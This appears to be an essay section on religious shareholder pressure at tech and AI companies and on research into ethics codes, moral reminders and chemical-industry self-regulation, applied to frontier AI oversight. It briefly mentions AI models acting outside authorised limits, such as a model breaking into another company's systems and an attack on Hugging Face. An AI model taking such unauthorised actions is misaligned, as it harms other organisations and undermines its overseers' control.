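The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a religious order, asked for an assessment of how Palantir, which sells data software to governments, affects human rights. Susan Francois, one of the sisters, says that 56% of non-insider investors voted for the proposal.

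### What the companies changed

Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the United Church of Canada's proposal. This is the only change that *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* connects with any of that year's ten shareholder proposals, and it came before the vote. The 2024 proposal on AI oversight may have encouraged Alphabet to act, but it won only 7.4% of the vote, which put little pressure on the board, and a new committee costs Alphabet almost nothing.

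Microsoft took a more costly step in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Investors had already filed their human rights proposal, but shareholders did not vote on it until December. Employees had also protested. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited The Guardian's reporting. The investors may have added to the pressure, but the reporting explains the timing better.

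ICCR's members had supported child safety proposals at Meta, but Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them every year. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholders had warned Meta about the problem, but it took legal claims to make the company pay.

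### A rule that may disappear

Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. In November 2025 the staff stopped ruling on most of these requests. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. In total, companies excluded 97 proposals from ICCR's members in this way during the 2026 season.

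On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule, and National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* quotes it as writing that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority." The agency also argues that state law and each company's own documents should decide what shareholders may propose.

If the rule didn't exist and neither state law nor the company's bylaws gave a similar right, a religious order could still present a proposal at the meeting, but it would generally have to send its own voting papers to the other shareholders. Few orders could afford to do that at Alphabet. Some states may also require far larger holdings. Texas already lets listed companies require proposers to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares.

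The SEC also objects that the rule gives shareholders leverage in negotiations, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. ICCR's members would agree that it does, since a company has more reason to talk to them if they can put a proposal on its ballot. The SEC has a fair point that someone with $2,000 of shares can make a company and its other owners spend time and money on a request that almost none of them support. But it could address this by raising the thresholds.

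Microsoft has promised to keep its current ownership thresholds for shareholder proposals for one more year, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. Paul Chesser, a conservative activist at the National Legal and Policy Center, secured the promise, which preserves a right that Catholic sisters also use.

### Does investor pressure work?

The best-known study of private talks is *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li. They examined 2,152 approaches that one large asset manager made to 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009 about environmental, social and governance problems. About 18% succeeded by the manager's own standards. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change. Investors who worked together succeeded more often on environmental and social problems.

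In the year after a successful approach, the company's shares beat comparable shares by about 7%. Unsuccessful approaches were not followed by a similar gain. Investors may have improved the companies, or well-run companies may have been more willing to agree. Either way, the result suggests that most of the changes did not hurt shareholders. The study is good evidence that investors can persuade companies to make cheap or profitable changes, but weak evidence that they could persuade a frontier developer to give up a lucrative model.

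Investors can also sell their shares, as churches, universities and pension funds did with companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Christopher Wazzan, found that the boycott had little visible effect on the companies' share prices or on South African financial markets, probably because other investors were willing to buy. The study measured financial effects, so the campaign could still have mattered by turning public opinion and Congress against apartheid.

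Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, selling changes a company's behaviour only if it lowers the share price by more than the change would cost. Investors who don't care about the harm the company does will buy at a small discount, so the price rarely falls that far. Voting works better if most shareholders care even slightly about other people.

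Suppose a safer policy would cost a company $100 million and spare the public $300 million of harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. If she valued a dollar of other people's money at only a tenth of a cent of her own, the $200 million net benefit to others would still be worth about $200,000 to her, so she would support the policy if her vote decided the matter. A founder who valued other people's money the same way but owned 6% of the company would lose $6 million and vote against it. Extra votes for founders therefore give control to the people with the most to lose from a costly moral decision.

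A founder can sometimes choose better than shareholders would. If most investors care only about money, they will vote the safer policy down, whereas a founder with an unusually strong conscience might adopt it. In the model, selling shares works better than voting in that situation, though neither usually produces the best result for society.

### What a stock market listing changes

Until 2026 a religious order had no way to file a shareholder proposal at OpenAI or Anthropic. Private companies choose their investors and aren't subject to Rule 14a-8. The order could own shares in Amazon or Google, whose stakes in Anthropic are each worth more than $100 billion, and ask those companies about Anthropic. But Anthropic gives its strategic partners only minimal voting rights, so even Amazon could not require it to act on the order's request.

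Religious investors could try to influence Elon Musk's AI business through shareholder votes once its parent company, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. Musk has 80% of the votes, according to the Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic order that campaigns against such concentrated voting power. A proposal he opposed would get only 20% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it.

If the SEC keeps its rule, someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic's shares on the day of its listing in November could file a proposal from November 2027, probably for a meeting in 2028. Investors with $2,000 would have to wait until late 2029. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' 50.1% of the votes applies to shareholder proposals generally. A proposal they opposed could therefore get at most 49.9%, and a result of 20% would mean that at least 40% of the other votes were in favour.

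Religious investors would therefore have to persuade four of the seven founders. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, The Straits Times reported, so a costly decision may be easier for them personally. If the founders refused, the investors could sell their shares, but this would do Anthropic little harm in the short term. Even before the listing, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

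The listing does give critics better information. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts and describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. A religious order could compare what the company tells investors about the dangers of its models with what it tells theologians.

OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing as Sam Altman warned about AI safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. It has also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors were more likely put off by the price than by moral concerns, but a moral boycott would also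 have to reduce demand to have any effect. After a listing, religious investors could question OpenAI's directors at its annual meeting, but the nonprofit foundation would still appoint those directors under the present structure.

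## What research on ethics codes, moral appeals and self-regulation found

Nobody can measure exactly how much the 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven mattered, because there is no comparison case in which they kept quiet. Researchers have made such comparisons in other settings. They have given an ethics code to some programmers but not others, surveyed Americans before and after a papal encyclical, and compared chemical companies that adopted a code of conduct with companies that didn't. A frontier AI lab differs from all of these settings, but the results give some idea of what to expect when moral guidance has little force behind it.

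### Programmers and a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing professionals, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

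Seeing the ethics code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Both groups also believed that their imaginary employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that belief. Participants were answering a questionnaire, so refusing had no consequences for them. At work, employees face deadlines and pressure from managers, which should make a code less effective. But they can also cite a code when refusing a manager's order, which the experiment did not test.

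McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in other professions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and others in which the code made no difference. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined over 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. It found that having a code did little by itself, but enforcing it was associated with better conduct.

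The Volkswagen story may have influenced students more than the ethics code did. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. The study did not control who knew the story, so the students who followed the news may simply have been more careful. But if the story made the difference, critics might achieve more by describing the consequences of a particular decision than by publishing principles. For OpenAI's engineers, the attack on Hugging Face is now such a story.

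Interviews suggest why ethics principles are hard to apply inside technology companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) talked to employees whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches and found it hard to express ethical problems in the numbers managers used to measure success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and raising a problem could put their careers at risk. The study had no comparison group, but it describes pressures that a questionnaire leaves out.

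### The Ten Commandments and the matrix test

Psychologists once had encouraging evidence that a brief moral reminder could reduce cheating. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, making people think about morality just before they have a chance to cheat should make them cheat less.

Researchers gave 229 people a sheet of number grids and asked them to find the numbers in each grid that added up to exactly 10. Two people, drawn at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Before the task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read at school. After the task, half of the participants tore out the sheet and kept it, so nobody could check their claims.

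Among participants who kept the sheet, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. The reminder of the Commandments appeared to have eliminated cheating.

Ten years later, *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment at 25 laboratories, using a plan the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 of the laboratories. Students who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than students who recalled books, a difference small enough to be chance. The margin of error ran from 0.09 fewer grids to 0.31 more, so even the largest reduction in that range was a small fraction of the original 1.45. The reminder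 worked no better at laboratories with more religious students.

A weakness of the replication is that the students may have cheated very little, leaving the reminder little to prevent. Among students who had recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't. Verschuere and colleagues also tried the original study's method, in which the researchers counted the correct answers of people who couldn't cheat instead of relying on their claims. The gap was then 0.56 grids after recalling books and 0.83 after recalling the Commandments, though part of it may come from students who solved a grid but forgot to mark their answer. Either way, there was no sign that the reminder had helped.

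A related 2012 paper by Mazar, Ariely and others reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers showed that some of the data were fabricated.

These experiments are weak evidence about the reminders that seemed to improve Claude's behaviour, because Anthropic had trained Claude on the commitments in those reminders. They are more relevant to executives, though they involved small sums and students who already knew the Commandments. The failure of reminders doesn't show that moral arguments fail too, because a good argument might give people a new reason to act, which a list of things they already believe does not.

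### What Americans made of *Laudato Si'*

In June 2015, Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical that made a long moral argument about climate change. Researchers have studied how Americans received this encyclical, which is the closest precedent for Leo's encyclical on AI.

*The Francis Effect* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) compared surveys from the spring and autumn of that year, before and after the pope's encyclical on climate change. Americans had become more concerned about global warming, especially Catholics. About 17% of Americans, and 35% of Catholics, said the pope's position had influenced their views. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and much else happened that year, including preparations for the Paris climate conference. The study also had no comparable population without an encyclical, so it couldn't isolate the encyclical's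 effect.

Nan Li, Joseph Hilgard and colleagues (2016) were more pessimistic in *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?* They surveyed more than 2,700 American adults shortly before and after the encyclical appeared, and found no general increase in concern about climate change. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned than liberals who hadn't, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also thought the pope less credible on the subject, which seems to be how they resolved the conflict between their church and their politics.

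The two results may differ partly because of timing. Francis visited the United States and spoke to Congress in September 2015, after Li's team had finished its survey but before Maibach's team ran its autumn survey. Some of the polarisation in Li's comparison could also have existed before the encyclical, because people who follow politics closely are more likely both to hear about an encyclical and to hold strong views already.

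American bishops did little to spread the pope's message on climate change, one of the main subjects of his encyclical. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke (2021), in *U.S. Catholic Bishops' Silence and Denialism on Climate Change*, examined 12,077 columns that bishops wrote for their diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019. Only 93, fewer than 1%, mentioned climate change. Bishops also teach in other ways, but many American Catholics probably heard little about the subject from their own bishop.

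None of these studies measured whether an oil company produced less oil. Their results are relevant to the slower route of influencing companies through voters and lawmakers. Leo has one advantage over Francis there, because fear of AI has divided Americans less clearly by party than climate change has. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, for example, signed the same statement against superintelligence. That may change now that President Trump has called the idea of AI going rogue a "hoax". Some of his Catholic supporters may decide that the pope doesn't understand the subject, as conservative Catholics did in 2015.

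### A chemical industry that graded itself

The best evidence about companies comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

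King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that about 3,600 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The researchers gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. Because larger plants emit more, they compared each plant's emissions with what was typical for its size and type of product.

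Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers already, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped.

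Total emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half at the time. A member could have mistakenly credited Responsible Care for its own falling emissions, and only the comparison with non-members reveals the mistake. The same caution applies to AI companies' compliance scores.

King and Lenox suggest that members did worse because the dirty companies among them faced less outside pressure. Once clean and dirty companies had all signed the same code, outsiders found it harder to tell them apart. Alternatively, members may have only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

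Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining the programme from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated the effect of membership using outside factors that made a company more likely to join. They concluded that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, which is equivalent to nearly four years of the average plant's reductions.

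The programme seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that joining the programme reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets into the newspapers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may never trace it to its source. If AI companies behave in the same way, their voluntary promises should do more to prevent conspicuous failures, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, than to prevent job losses or loneliness among users.

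Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. After one company has an accident, investors and the public often think worse of the others too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If accidents really had become rarer, people had some reason to feel reassured about safety, but they had no reason to feel reassured about pollution. The companies may have joined in good faith, but the result was much like ethics washing.

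### Adding auditors

As regulations expanded, the share of the Responsible Care programme that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. People outside the industry were also asking for independent checks. The association's members argued fiercely over whether to let outsiders certify them, and the association made certification mandatory from 2005.

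Economists then tested the audits by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. The audits may still have had an effect too small or too uneven to detect.

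Andrew King, whose study with Lenox had embarrassed the industry, was more hopeful. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credited the industry with responding to the research by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He wrote that his newer work "seems to suggest" the changes had helped, because members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But unlike the two later studies, the paper he cited could not have tested the audits' effect, because it dates from 2005, the year certification became mandatory.

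The auditors may have achieved so little because they certified only that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that it polluted less than before. A company with modest goals and good records could pass. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 could run into the same problem, because an auditor can confirm that a developer follows its own procedures without confirming that those procedures are strict enough.

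### When companies kept their word

Some self-regulation does work. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and they competed less than the chemical companies in Responsible Care did because the government regulated their markets. It was also backed by a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

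In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US plants in many industries that were covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the government that they would police themselves. Companies were more likely to keep the promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a bad record were also less likely to keep it, although they had the most to improve.

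Inspections helped while threats didn't, possibly because a company that makes a promise under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and loses interest when it does. Repeated inspections give even a sincere company a reason to keep up its standards. On this evidence, Anthropic's voluntary decision to let evaluators in is a better sign than a promise made during an investigation would be, but regulators would still have to watch Anthropic and its rivals.

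This finding also complicates the example of the two racing labs, where the effects of a fine and a guilty conscience added up. If the threat of a fine makes executives think of safety as something they do for the regulator, their conscience restrains them less, and part of the fine's effect only makes up for that loss.

### How AI companies might differ

Moral texts with no consequences attached did little to change how programmers, students and chemical companies behaved. The main exception comes from surveys about *Laudato Si'*, in which some Americans said the pope had changed their views. But opinion is easier to change than conduct, and Li's team doubted that even opinion had changed overall. The evidence on oversight is less consistent. Government inspections and the nuclear industry's system were associated with better conduct, but the chemical industry's private audits made no detectable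 difference.

Only a few companies train frontier models, which should make them easier to watch than the roughly 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's study. Each also has more to lose from a disaster that discredits the whole industry. King and Lenox found that large and well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, presumably for that reason, though joining didn't make them cleaner. In these respects frontier AI looks more like nuclear power, but it lacks two other conditions that helped the nuclear institute succeed. AI companies compete intensely, and no regulator can shut one down as readily as the nuclear commission could shut a reactor.

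High stakes could make AI companies either more or less careful, as they do in the models of racing labs. Fear of a catastrophe gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, much as the risk of explosions does for a chemical company, though an executive who is sure that the company's AI systems are safe won't have this reason. A bigger prize also makes racing more tempting.

Many people at AI companies also believe they are working for humanity's benefit, but that may not make them more receptive to moral advice. In the programmers' experiment, 159 of the 168 participants said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, yet the code made no detectable difference to their choices. People who already think of themselves as ethical may assume that the advice is meant for someone else. Belief in a mission can also make the argument that "someone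 worse would build it" more persuasive. Still, employees with strong convictions can resign, complain or talk to evaluators, as some have, whereas a chemical plant's code of conduct gave its workers no such power.

The chemical studies were possible only because American law makes plants report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish no comparable figure. A law could require one, for instance by making every developer report each time a model acted outside its authorised limits, how severe the incident was, and how much the model was used. Researchers could then check whether companies that sign accords and consult theologians have fewer incidents than companies that don't.
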